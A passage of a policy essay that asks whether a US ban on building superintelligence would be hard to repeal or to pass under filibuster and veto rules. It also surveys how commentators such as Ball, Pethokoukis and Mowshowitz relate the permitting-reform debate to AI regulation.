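If a ban did pass, the same rules would make it hard to remove. Forty-one senators or a majority of the House could block a repeal. A president who favoured the ban could veto a repeal, and just over a third of either chamber could sustain the veto. By then the public might have changed its mind, as it did about nuclear power in some states. Repeal could still be easier than this, because a majority of senators can change the filibuster rule.

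Existing rules can outlast efforts to remove them, as state AI laws did when both attempts in Congress to preempt them failed. Broadband Breakfast quotes a lawyer who warned that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits. However, the 99–1 vote against the first attempt is a poor example of vetocracy, since nearly every senator was on the winning side. The second attempt fits a little better, because Reason judged that a separate preemption bill would probably fall short of 60 votes, although it might also have lacked a simple majority.

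Congress could reverse the default by giving a ban an expiry date. If the ban lapsed after five years unless Congress renewed it, 41 senators could end it by blocking renewal, rather than preserve it by blocking repeal. That would guard against the ban outlasting the reasons for it, but a determined minority could then allow superintelligence to be built before anybody knew how to control it.

Ball approves of some of these obstacles. He told Tegmark that the American system makes new laws hard to pass because the founders distrusted "raw democratic impulse". Critics of vetocracy usually complain about that difficulty. If most voters really want superintelligence banned and Congress can't pass a ban, the lack of a ban fits Fukuyama's definition of vetocracy at least as well as a ban would.

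### Who has made the argument about vetocracy

Critics of AI regulation often borrow from the argument about permitting, but none seems to have made the full case against a public consent rule. Ball comes closest. In *Here's what I think we should do*, he warns that AI could face a "NEPA-esque legal regime", similar to federal environmental review, if officials treated a federal guide to managing AI risks as binding. That would burden developers with paperwork, but it would not give the public a vote. His essay about the teachers' unions explains how organized groups could capture a regulator, and his FDA example explains how rules can outlast their purpose. Together these arguments make up much of the warning about vetocracy, but he applies them to regulators rather than referendums.

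James Pethokoukis, who writes a pro-growth newsletter, makes a looser comparison. In *AI frontier models as America's new frontier* (2026), he accuses the AI safety movement of "printing the permission slips" and links it to those who called for social upheaval to stop climate change. He thinks ordinary opponents of data centres mostly care about power, land and water, while professional activists are using the issue to attack AI itself. This claim about motives doesn't settle whether a consent rule would stall.

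Other writers see no contradiction between wanting faster permits and wanting to hold back superintelligence. *Ninety-five theses on AI* argues that a person can be an "accelerationist" about housing and transport and still worry about the risks of future AI. Mowshowitz, who supports permitting reform, also signed the Statement because he believes superintelligence built under present conditions would probably kill everyone. He had declined to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He was glad at the time that the letter existed, but now thinks he was wrong to be, because critics have since used it to mock people who warn about advanced AI.
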